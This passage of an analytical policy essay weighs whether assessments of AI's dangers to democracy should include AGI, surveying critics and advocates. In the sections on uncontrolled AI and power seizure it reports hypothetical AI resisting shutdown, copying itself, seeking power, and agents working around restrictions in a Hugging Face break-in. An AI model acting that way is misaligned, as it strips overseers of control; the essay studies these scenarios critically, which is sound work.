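Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write about what AI researchers should aim for, so their argument has to be extended to cover assessments. An assessor has to specify who might be hurt, how it would happen, and what warning signs to watch for. An assessor who lists only "AGI" has specified none of these. Nor can anyone show that the danger has passed, so the entry could stay on a government's risk list forever.

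Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks the problem is deeper than loose wording, and if he is right, better definitions won't solve it. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), a summary of his argument, lists three fallacies in predictions of doom: assuming that a machine can have general intelligence, crediting it with human-like desires such as self-preservation, and misjudging the power that superior calculation would give it. The journal version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion in its subtitle.

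His point about desires is sound as psychology, but it gives an assessor less reassurance than it seems to. A system that keeps working toward a goal after being told to stop is a problem whether or not it wants anything. The studies of deception that Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded concern what models do, and the main difficulty with them is whether the tests are realistic.

Another reply is to define AGI better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a careful definition, such as Google DeepMind's graded scheme, might avoid some of the traps. They still reject AGI as a goal for the whole field, partly because of the term's cultural baggage. However well researchers define AGI, they write, interested parties can project a utopia or a dystopia onto it to support their calls for power and resources.

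An assessment can solve this more easily by dropping the term "AGI" and describing the harm by what it requires. A scenario in which a leader replaces soldiers with obedient machines meets the first recommendation of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, which is to use specific language. They also point out that privacy and fairness are contested ideas and that disagreement about them can be healthy. Legislators still regulate both. Vagueness is therefore a good reason to reject a chapter titled "AGI", but a weaker reason to reject one on a specified seizure of power.

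*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a Tech Policy Press article by one of the paper's sixteen authors, applies the argument to politics. It cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. But a researcher who feared AGI would choose the same answer, so the figure is weak evidence about whether officials should study the danger. In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That is more relevant, though the survey dates from March 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's president said the company had reached AGI.

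### Who gains from the talk

Critics of the industry say that an assessment describing all-powerful AI may help companies promote their products. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" in *The AGI Mythology*, part of a 2025 report. It argues that companies attract investment in data centers by telling investors that AGI is close, and can then excuse present harms by pointing to future benefits. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's effect on the climate by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

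AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect as the promises, because both depict flawed systems as immensely powerful. It thinks the warnings also encourage the idea that the United States must beat China to the technology. It compares this with the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money amid fears that Japan would dominate AI, and which AI Now says everyone regards as a failure.

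*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects many versions of the argument that talk of existential risk serves corporate interests. According to these arguments, such talk makes a company's products sound sophisticated, helps it recruit and attracts investment. It also gives executives access to the officials writing the rules, whom they can tell that the danger is terrifying and that only the companies can help. The resulting rules may burden smaller competitors, or cover only hypothetical machines and leave disputes over copyright, pay and privacy unaddressed. Media companies also benefit, because stories of doom attract readers. Bristow and colleagues conclude that well-meaning academics can end up promoting corporate interests.

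A claim can serve an interest and still be true. Flood warnings, for example, can be accurate even though they help companies sell flood barriers. But a company's commercial interest does justify giving less weight to its own word. A team might reasonably ignore an executive's announcement that AGI has arrived and rely on experiments by people with no commercial interest in the result.

Every possible reaction by companies also counts as confirmation of the argument, which is the fault that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find in claims about AGI. On this view, companies that resist rules about uncontrolled AI are protecting profits, and companies that welcome the rules are shutting out competitors. Either explanation could be true in a given case, and someone could check it against lobbying records and compliance costs. The argument also doesn't fit everyone who gives warnings. Coxon left Anthropic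 publicly, which is hard to explain as an attempt to sell its products.

AI Now's point partly withstands this objection because it is about the effects of the talk, whatever the speakers' motives. Some critics would settle for an acknowledgment. Bristow and colleagues report that these critics want people who study existential risk to admit that the subject benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. An assessment could include that acknowledgment in a sentence and identify which of its sources work for AI companies.

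### A choice that belongs to voters

Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." To critics, statements like this make a decision sound like something outside anyone's control. A handful of companies choose to spend money on building these systems, governments choose to let them, and either could choose otherwise.

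The belief that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, creates what AI Now calls a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI their citizens already live with. Expecting AGI can also become a reason to change institutions now. AI Now cites a widespread feeling that government will have to be taken apart and rebuilt because superintelligent AI may be around the corner. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock "speculative non-fiction about AGI" for treating AGI as a solvent that will dissolve the impurities of human institutions, which in a democracy include legislatures and courts.

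This argument is especially strong for a report on democracy. A chapter that begins "when AGI arrives" treats the decision to build it as already made. Its recommendations will then be about adaptation, such as retraining workers, and it will describe the public as people affected by AGI rather than as voters with a say in whether to build it.

But a warning can be conditional. An engineer who describes what would happen if a dam failed isn't predicting that it will, and may be trying to get it repaired. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe mentioned "super" AI partly to suggest a moratorium on developing it, which makes sense only if governments can stop that development. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI. They fear that a public that waits may lose its chance to decide, and they think silence leaves the decision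 with the companies.

So the argument from agency is mainly an objection to writing about "when" AGI will arrive, as if it were inevitable. It would rule out many documents that do this, but very few that treat AGI as a proposal.

### Looking decades ahead without AGI

Some people who would leave speculative scenarios out still care about the long term. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), Dean Jackson, who researches democracy and technology, and Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation, write that with the 2024 elections over, attention should shift to dangers that are years or decades away. They separate these dangers from warnings about human extinction, uncontrolled AI and AGI, a term they call vague.

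One prediction is that AI will damage communication between citizens and their representatives. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing "net neutrality", the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received 22 million. About a third came from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had created, and another third came from one student. Generative AI makes it easier to produce fake comments like these. Pollsters may also start using it to infer what people who don't answer surveys would have said, which would replace real voters with hypothetical ones.

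Jackson and Woolley think that using a model to predict people's opinions loses more than accuracy. When researchers brought 500 American voters together to discuss divisive issues, the participants became less hostile to the other party and their opinions moved closer together. Even a model that predicted opinions perfectly wouldn't have this effect, because nobody would have to listen to anyone else.

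Jackson and Woolley next turn to economic inequality, which research has found to be a strong predictor of democratic decline. They also draw on the theory that wealthy elites have tolerated democracy because they needed educated workers and had to put up with their demands. If these elites come to believe that AI can replace those workers, they have less reason to tolerate democracy, and elections might continue only as a façade.

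Finally, Jackson and Woolley expect reliable information to become scarcer. Chatbots answer questions that once sent readers to news sites, so publishers lose income, and a few technology companies gain influence over what the public hears. They cite Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which answered unrelated questions with conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

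None of these predictions is a documented harm, so a strict evidence rule would exclude much of the essay. Jackson and Woolley object to stories in which AI, rather than people, determines what happens. In their own account, lobbying and rivalry between great powers lead governments to adopt AI with little regulation, and people are responsible at every step. They still call the risks of runaway AI real but often sensationalized, and compare governing AI to driving, where one has to watch both the car in front and the long curve ahead.

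The boundary around speculative scenarios is hardest to hold on inequality. To support their case, they cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could replace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. An economy in which owners no longer need most workers is close to what OpenAI's charter means by AGI. It also resembles the power-concentration scenario, in which rulers no longer need citizens' cooperation, except that it comes about through the labor market rather than a coup. Their argument can work with weaker AI, because owners might act on a mistaken belief that workers are replaceable. But the more capable AI becomes, the more the future in their argument resembles the one they set aside.

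### Normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a detailed alternative to scenarios of sudden transformation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were "normal" in their sense because people adopted them gradually and kept control of them. They contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species, and they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

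Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. A laboratory may improve its models every few months, but a hospital that wants to use one still has to buy a product, reorganize its staff, and satisfy regulators. These delays give institutions time to notice problems and adapt. Since Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast "takeoff", they see no need to imagine a world further ahead than the one they describe. If that world comes about, they think, people will then be better placed to prepare for whatever follows.

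This argument gives an assessment team a principled reason to leave out AGI without claiming that AI is weak, but little reason to leave out present harms. A review of the essay in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the thesis and softened it in places. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that people who came round to their view after a disappointing GPT-5 might have misunderstood it, because the thesis doesn't depend on any particular model. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute it. Rapid change in the economy and institutions would count against it, but the journalist Derek Thompson, whose doubts they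 answered in May 2026, found little sign of that. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepts much of the economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities, in hacking and biology for example, may justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that they never based their argument about misuse on slow adoption. An attacker, they write, doesn't have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. The damage from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

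They prefer resilience, meaning many defenses spread across society, to restrictions on who may have powerful models. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it is taken before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They don't rule out extraordinary measures, but they ask for a stronger justification for them. They also predict that governments that neglect resilience now may be forced to adopt such measures later.

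Scenarios of power concentration differ in how much AI adoption they require. A ruler who wants an army of obedient machines has to buy them, test them and train people to maintain them, which would give legislators and generals years to object. A company executive who secretly uses an unreleased model to hack or blackmail opponents needs none of this. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't depend on adoption either, because the agents responsible were still being tested. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect time before the first kind of coup, but it doesn't justify leaving the executive's secret model out of an assessment of democratic harm.

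The word "normal" has drawn criticism from both directions. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, objects to treating AI as normal. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting steady progress over a few decades toward systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and suggests that nobody would ordinarily call that normal. If the post is right about Narayanan's view, he and people who expect AGI disagree largely about when such systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

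In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan himself called threats to humanity's existence "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them. He expects AI's effects, good and bad, to take decades. A report covering the next five years could omit AGI on that basis, but one covering as long a period as Jackson and Woolley do would have to explain why it left AGI out.

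## The case for including AGI and uncontrolled AI

Deepfakes, bots and false claims about polling places can distort an election, but whoever wins still depends on voters, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Most people who list AI's dangers to democracy assume that this dependence will last. People who want assessments to include AGI think it may end, and offer several separate arguments. Each argument links something AI could do, through a series of steps, to the failure of an institution. Some steps have much weaker support than others, so a team could reasonably include one argument and leave out another.

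### Handing over the work of government

*Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) describes how a country could lose its democracy without a coup or an AI malfunction. The scenario starts with an AI that is better than most people at all cognitive tasks. Governing consists largely of such tasks, including writing, applying and enforcing rules, so schools, workplaces, regulators, courts and election offices would have a strong reason to let the AI do them. Once it was doing this work, people would be tempted to let it choose which tasks to pursue, and then set society's priorities. If new threats also arose faster than people could understand them, governments might give the AI blanket authority to act for everyone. Elections could continue throughout, although voters would have little left to decide.

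Perfect alignment, meaning that the AI reliably pursues the goals people give it, doesn't break this chain. If anything, people would more readily hand authority to a trustworthy AI. Lazar and Pascal argue that human supervision isn't enough either, because people predictably fail to use the control it gives them. They cite decades of research on automation, in fields from manufacturing to algorithmic trading, as showing that people who merely oversee a machine can't be relied on at critical moments.

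The early steps have some support. According to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), AI is already changing democratic government step by step, largely without citizens' notice or consent. Bullock, Hammond and Krier's *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) cites a US government inventory, begun in 2023, that listed more than 1,000 federal uses of AI, such as forecasting crop yields and identifying possible fraud. But most of these systems gave officials data or advice, and none were agents that completed varied and complex work on their own.

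The argument's least supported step is from AI doing the government's work to AI choosing its goals. Research on automation shows that people supervise machines badly, but this doesn't establish that parliaments would give up the power to set priorities. The argument also needs a more capable AI than its definition of AGI requires. Lazar and Pascal set the threshold at the median person, and an AI at that level wouldn't outperform a trained judge or tax inspector. They need something closer to the "Expert AGI" that Bullock and colleagues consider, which performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

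People might also refuse to take that step. According to Dorrell's article *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the economist Daniel Susskind thinks we may feel morally obliged to keep people in politics, although that feeling could weaken as AI improves. Tom Davidson, who studies advanced AI at the research organization Forethought, said in a 2026 interview (Gultasli, *Tom Davidson*) that people will always have a role on the "demand side". AI might write the policies, but citizens would still decide how they wanted to be governed, much as customers decide what to buy.

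Davidson's comparison also illustrates Lazar and Pascal's fear. Customers choose among products that somebody else designed, while citizens of a democracy are supposed to have a say in the options they are offered. Lazar and Pascal similarly distinguish democratic "inputs" from democratic control, because whoever invites the inputs decides which subjects are open to discussion. Davidson sees no guarantee that people will keep even the customer's role.

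### Permission to build AGI

Lazar and Pascal ask a prior question, which is whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI. A few people at even fewer companies are now deciding this, and a board of directors can't represent everyone whose life would change. Most public debate has been about guardrails, which takes for granted that the project will go ahead. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether it should. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology.

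Lazar and Pascal argue that a public vote in favor of building AGI wouldn't be enough to make the project democratic. Developers would face many later decisions, such as which data to train on, and investors who had put in tens of billions of dollars would push for the profitable choice. Lazar and Pascal cite the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and took him back within days. They propose adding a well-funded public developer, driven only by the public interest, alongside the private ones. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an article in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, criticizes an OpenAI plan to consult representative members of the public on similar grounds, because the discussions would be non-binding and would avoid matters such as who approves new releases and who gets the money.

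Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, shares the worry about concentrated power but sees "ominous implications" in the popular complaint that AI isn't happening democratically. Liberal democracies don't usually put inventions to a vote, and a government that could forbid any research it considered transformative would have a dangerous power. Supporters of a ban on pursuing AGI would have to show that AGI is unusually dangerous, which requires judging the advanced-AI scenarios. But companies are openly trying to build AGI, and that is enough reason to ask whether it is unusually dangerous.

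### When rulers no longer need citizens

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho examines what would happen if AI and robots could do nearly everything people do for the economy and the state. He calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences. He contrasts it with the 2023 forecast by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that AI would lower many people's wages without ending work.

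Like Jackson and Woolley, Carvalho argues that elites accepted democracy partly because they needed workers. He adds that European elites feared riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Even feudal lords, he notes, needed peasants to grow their food and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run their estates. He thinks AGI and humanoid robots could end this mutual dependence between elites and workers, and that military power would no longer depend on the size and health of the population.

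If jobs disappeared, governments would also lose much of their income from employment taxes just as more people needed support. Dorrell reports that these taxes supplied just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Governments could tax capital instead, but capital moves easily between countries. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and switches it to making robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. Nobody buys or sells anything, so there is nothing for the state to tax. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both endorsed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but in that case it would depend on the goodwill of people who gained nothing by funding it.

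Protest would also become less effective, because strikes by workers whose labor nobody needs would not hurt employers, and AI makes dissent easier to suppress. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases quell it.

The most doubtful step in the argument is that rulers who no longer needed citizens would stop answering to them. They would have less reason to answer to them, but constitutions, courts and voting habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. Carvalho replies that the wealthy would lose their sense of shared identity as they withdrew from everyone else, but he has no direct evidence for this, because no country has ever had an economy that could do without most of its people. Oil states may be the closest comparison. Governments with large oil revenues need less tax from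 their citizens, and many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If Norway is a good guide, established democracies might survive a loss of citizens' leverage that would prevent new democracies from forming.

Workers could lose their leverage even if AGI were cheap. Carvalho considers a scenario in which no company has a lasting lead and anyone can run AGI. He thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. The leading AI companies then couldn't coerce their customers by threatening to cut them off, but every employer could still replace its workers, regardless of who owned the best model.

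People may use their leverage while they still have it. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers struck for a ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks. They won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the full ban. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. Such resistance could slow automation enough for new jobs to appear. An assessment that warned of lost leverage would give unions and legislators a reason to bargain early.

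Carvalho describes a chain of events that begins with a fall in tax revenue and, in the most extreme outcome, ends with a tiny elite living among robots after the rest of humanity has been eliminated. That ending is far more speculative than the first step, and an assessment could include the early steps without endorsing it.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues worry that the state could become either too strong or too weak. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, in which the state is strong enough to provide order and society is strong enough to restrain it. A state that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to govern is an "absent Leviathan". A new technology can push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

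The despotic route starts with cheap monitoring. Police now usually review camera footage after someone reports a crime, but an AI could analyze every feed continually. Many laws work tolerably only because officers overlook minor breaches. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty intersections. US regulators had Tesla recall the software in 2022, although a human driver who does the same usually goes unpunished. A government able to enforce every law this strictly could charge nearly anyone with something, including its critics. Government agencies might also become large automated systems that very few people direct.

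On the other route, AGI spreads to companies, citizens and criminals faster than to the state. They could use it to hide money in complex financial structures or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents could produce more activity than officials could track. Hostile groups could undermine elections or organize insurgencies. Citizens might then lose faith in a government that could no longer enforce its laws.

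The framework depends most on an assumption about who gets the capability first, for which there is little evidence. Without that assumption, the theory is consistent with the state becoming either too strong or too weak, so almost any bad outcome would seem to confirm it. The remedies also conflict, because wider access to AI protects society from a despotic state but makes an absent state more likely. Bullock and colleagues admit that nobody can fully anticipate AGI's effects and offer their analysis as a partial list of institutions likely to be affected.

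AI might also strengthen both sides about equally. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) starts from the maxim that AI amplifies good and bad actors who pursue the same goals they always had. For example, AI helps a foreign intelligence service write propaganda in another language and a challenger with little money produce campaign materials. The maxim describes present tools well, but it fits less well if AI replaces the people whose cooperation a government needs, because they would lose the power that came from being needed.

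Bullock and colleagues also expect benefits. The US tax agency's automated system audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for it to process, and Black single mothers have borne much of the burden. A more capable AI could consider people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. Such benefits would give some citizens good reason to want decisions delegated to AI, and an assessment of harm that ignored them would miss an important part of the pressure to delegate.

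### Seizing power with obedient machines

Unlike a coup, the loss of leverage could happen without anyone intending to end democracy. Today, as Davidson explained to Gultasli, officials who receive an illegal order can question it or work slowly, but developers could program AI for complete obedience. A head of state could then replace much of the civil service with it. Davidson sees an early version of this logic in Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which set out to remove inefficiency from the federal bureaucracy. A government could replace officials for the respectable reason of efficiency and, as a side effect, lose the people able to refuse illegal orders.

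Secrecy would help the hypothetical executive who uses an unreleased model to gain power. Davidson is particularly concerned about a feedback loop in which AI improves the algorithms used to build the next AI. The loop needs no new data centers, so outsiders might not notice it. A company might also keep its best systems for its own research, or restrict access to dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of its skill at hacking. Each choice could be sensible, but together they might leave a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of a technology that the rest of society barely knew about. Outsiders also can't currently tell whether a company has biased its AI in its own favor, which would make a hidden loyalty hard to find.

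The dangers could reinforce one another. In a podcast interview that Qureshi summarizes, the researcher Rose Hadshar argues that economic disempowerment weakens people's ability to resist and AI's disruption of public knowledge keeps them from noticing what is happening, which makes a power grab easier.

The hardest step to support is the last one, from obedient AI to control of a country. Hacking a ministry or blackmailing legislators wouldn't by itself let a plotter govern, and existing armies, police forces and courts would still be in the way. Slow adoption would also give people time to notice a robot army, and rival companies and foreign governments would probably have capable AI of their own. The scenario is most convincing where the plotter already holds office, because a president can replace the people in the army instead of having to defeat it.

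A coup carried out with AI requires the AI to follow orders, whereas in a loss of control it doesn't. An assessment team therefore can't describe both as the expected result of the same technology, but a coup could be followed by loss of control. Plotters who depend on AI would have to trust it, and couldn't easily ask other people to check it without revealing the plot. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would already have removed the officials best placed to stop it.

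### AI that no one can correct

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), one of the two essays on uncontrolled AI in the Journal of Democracy symposium, Yoshua Bengio compares instructing an AI to writing a contract. Nobody can write down everything they want from a contractor, so a very capable one may meet the contract's terms while defeating its purpose. An AI can do the same with its instructions. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind current AI, argues that even a slight mismatch between the instructions and what people want could lead an AI to develop goals such as gaining power or preserving itself, because these are useful for almost any other goal. It might then resist shutdown, copy itself to other computers and secure its own electricity. He thinks it might even try to control or eliminate people, especially if it could command robots.

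In *The Danger of Runaway AI*, Davidson (2023) describes a similar sequence, in which developers build AI that is superhuman at persuasion, strategy, hacking and research, design it to pursue goals on its own, accidentally give it the wrong goals, and lose control of it. In 2023 he thought this could cause extreme harm within five to twenty years. People would also lose self-government, because they would no longer make the decisions that mattered.

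Bengio also argues that democratic checks and balances make catastrophe less likely, which makes the subject especially relevant to a report on democracy. In his view, dictators can act faster, but they are too confident in their own interpretations and care more about keeping power than about risks to the population. He compares them to AI trained by maximum likelihood, which settles on the single explanation that best fits the data. Democratic decision-making, he suggests, is more like Bayesian reasoning, which keeps every plausible explanation and weights each by its probability.

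Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a new system is safe and 40% likely that it is dangerous. A ruler who considers only the more likely possibility would switch it on, while a government that weighs both would have to ask whether the benefits justify a 40% chance of disaster. If Bengio is right, present damage to democracy also makes loss of control over AI more likely. The Westminster Foundation made a similar argument before the 2023 summit.

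Bengio's comparison is an analogy, and he offers no evidence that democracies have managed dangerous technologies better than dictatorships have. Most of the leading AI companies are based in a democracy and are racing one another. Davidson's later remarks also weaken the comparison. He described the US Congress as gridlocked and said that democracies already struggle to keep up with technology. If events moved ten times faster, a decision that took a government one day would set it back as much as a ten-day delay does now. Both men could be right, because deliberation seems more valuable when a country is deciding whether to build a dangerous system, and speed matters more once the system is causing harm. Bengio's own remedies also carry risks for democracy, since he concedes that licensing could concentrate power in a few laboratories.

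The least supported step in the chain is from an AI with some unintended goals to one that can defeat every later attempt to correct it. The break-in at Hugging Face showed agents working around their restrictions, but people regained control. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and worked at Meta at the time, publicly rejected the 2023 warnings. Bengio replies that disagreement among experts shows great uncertainty, and that caution is necessary because there is no clear evidence against the extreme risks. That puts the burden of proof on the skeptics, and the same reasoning would justify including many other disasters that nobody can rule out. Including these scenarios requires a stronger reason, such as a plausible mechanism that has been partly observed.

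### Lead time, irreversibility and intent

Some arguments for inclusion don't depend on any one chain of events, and the best known concerns lead time. Davidson argued in 2023 that runaway AI could emerge very suddenly, especially if AI had begun to accelerate its own development, so rules written after the problem appeared might come too late. In the 2026 interview, Davidson put the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, at about 50% within five years. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, so on that forecast a government that waited for the first clear sign of trouble might not finish its law in time. Bullock and colleagues therefore ask governments to plan for failures in advance and test their institutions against them.

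Early action can be badly aimed. Davidson considers the early stifling of nuclear energy an enormous mistake, and for now he firmly supports only transparency about how companies build and test their systems. His 50% is also one researcher's judgment. But the nuclear example concerns regulation, whereas a chapter in an assessment burdens no industry. The chapter could also list the signs that should prompt stronger measures, such as an AI company that no longer needs people to do its research. Lead time is therefore a much better reason to study a scenario than to legislate against it.

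One argument for including these scenarios is that the harm could be irreversible. Voters can usually repair a mistake, for example by replacing a government that handled deepfakes badly, but they can't vote out a system that has taken away their power to choose. Lazar and Pascal fear that AGI would worsen people's habit of deferring to computers, "perhaps irreversibly". Carvalho wants governments to act before the people who gain from AI become too entrenched to challenge. In Romania in 1989, the army changed sides during an uprising and the dictatorship collapsed. A dictatorship that relied on obedient machines might last much longer, because they wouldn't change sides.

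Permanence is still an assumption, though. Many regimes that seemed secure have fallen, and machines break down, run out of parts and have rivals. Present harms can also be hard to undo. A country that slides into autocracy because of ordinary propaganda may take decades to recover. Irreversibility is a reason to give a scenario extra weight only if there is some evidence for the steps leading to it.

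The last general argument is that companies intend to build AGI. Lazar and Pascal wrote in early 2024 that the leading developers had made it their explicit mission and expected to succeed within two to five years, between 2026 and 2029. On this view, an assessment should examine AGI before it is built, as a local council would examine the plans for a chemical plant. Critics reply that such announcements help companies raise money, and that companies often miss their goals. Carvalho mentions that Microsoft has agreed to buy fusion power by 2028 from a plant that doesn't yet exist. The announcements are better evidence that companies are trying to build AGI than that they will succeed.

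Developers' stated aims also support some of the chains better than others. Companies say they want AI that can do most human work, which the delegation and lost-leverage arguments depend on. None says it wants AI that nobody can correct, and several employ teams to prevent it. The case for including uncontrolled AI therefore has to rest on evidence that developers might fail to keep control, which their ambitions alone don't provide.

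## The case for treating present and future harms as one process

People who want AGI in an assessment and people who want it left out usually agree that it is a separate subject from present harms. Some researchers rejected that division years before the open letters of 2023. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake because current policies and research on privacy or biased algorithms could also affect what happens with much more capable AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the two labels ambiguous and a poor guide to what researchers actually disagree about. Within months of the extinction statement, Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggested that the two camps borrow the methods companies use to manage risk. In their example, one executive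 at a chemical manufacturer worries about spills, another worries about whether a carbon-heavy business can survive, and competent managers plan for both. They admit that this approach won't satisfy critics who think that even discussing extinction serves a political agenda. It also still treats present and future harms as separate risks, whereas other researchers claim that present harms can grow into future ones.

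### Many small failures

Philosophers who write about AI and human extinction have usually imagined one sudden disaster. In a standard example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible wipes out humanity, partly so that nobody can switch it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and proposes an "accumulative" one, in which many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage to markets, democratic institutions or public trust. Each loss leaves society less able to absorb the next, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

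Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, constant surveillance has led people to censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust what they hear. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

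An attack that caused a blackout on this scale would be a catastrophe for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion adds. Kasirzadeh considers a different objection, that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but most governments and economies recovered from it. Kasirzadeh also accepts that researchers don't yet know which early warnings would show that a society was close to the threshold.

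Kasirzadeh concludes that separating social risks from existential ones is "epistemically unsound". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already made a more modest version of the argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They treat existing AI as a "risk factor", something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilization but could push governments toward weapons that would. AI could do the same by intensifying an arms race, even without AGI. An assessment team could accept this argument without believing that deepfakes lead to extinction.

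### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that could end badly without any sudden shock. They observe that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people. This is partly because people deliberately influence these systems, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Carvalho fears that rulers will stop depending on them. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, and those that destroyed their followers tended to disappear.

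The people who run companies and ministries have to keep everyone else healthy, educated and cooperative to get things done. AI could remove this dependence without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets faster and cheaper machines decide, and a government that insists on them falls behind its rivals. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes the replacement more likely. The dependence could disappear even if each AI does exactly what its owner asked.

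Governments could respond to people's loss of economic power by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could reduce citizens' political power, because they would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies that profited from automation would also have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising against attempts to slow it.

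In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy and the government do. In absolute disempowerment, the harsher outcome, they can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the harsher outcome as a flowchart that leads from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and then to people who can't afford to survive. The flowchart makes the last step look as well supported as the others. Employers do replace workers with machines, but destitution in a growing economy would also require governments and voters to allow it year after year.

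### How AI could break the link between citizens and government

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens vote, protest, sue or comment on a proposed rule. In processing, officials, legislators and judges weigh what they have received. In feedback, they announce and explain their decisions, so that people can challenge those decisions and choose what to do next. AI can break the connection between these stages even if no single output is false or harmful.

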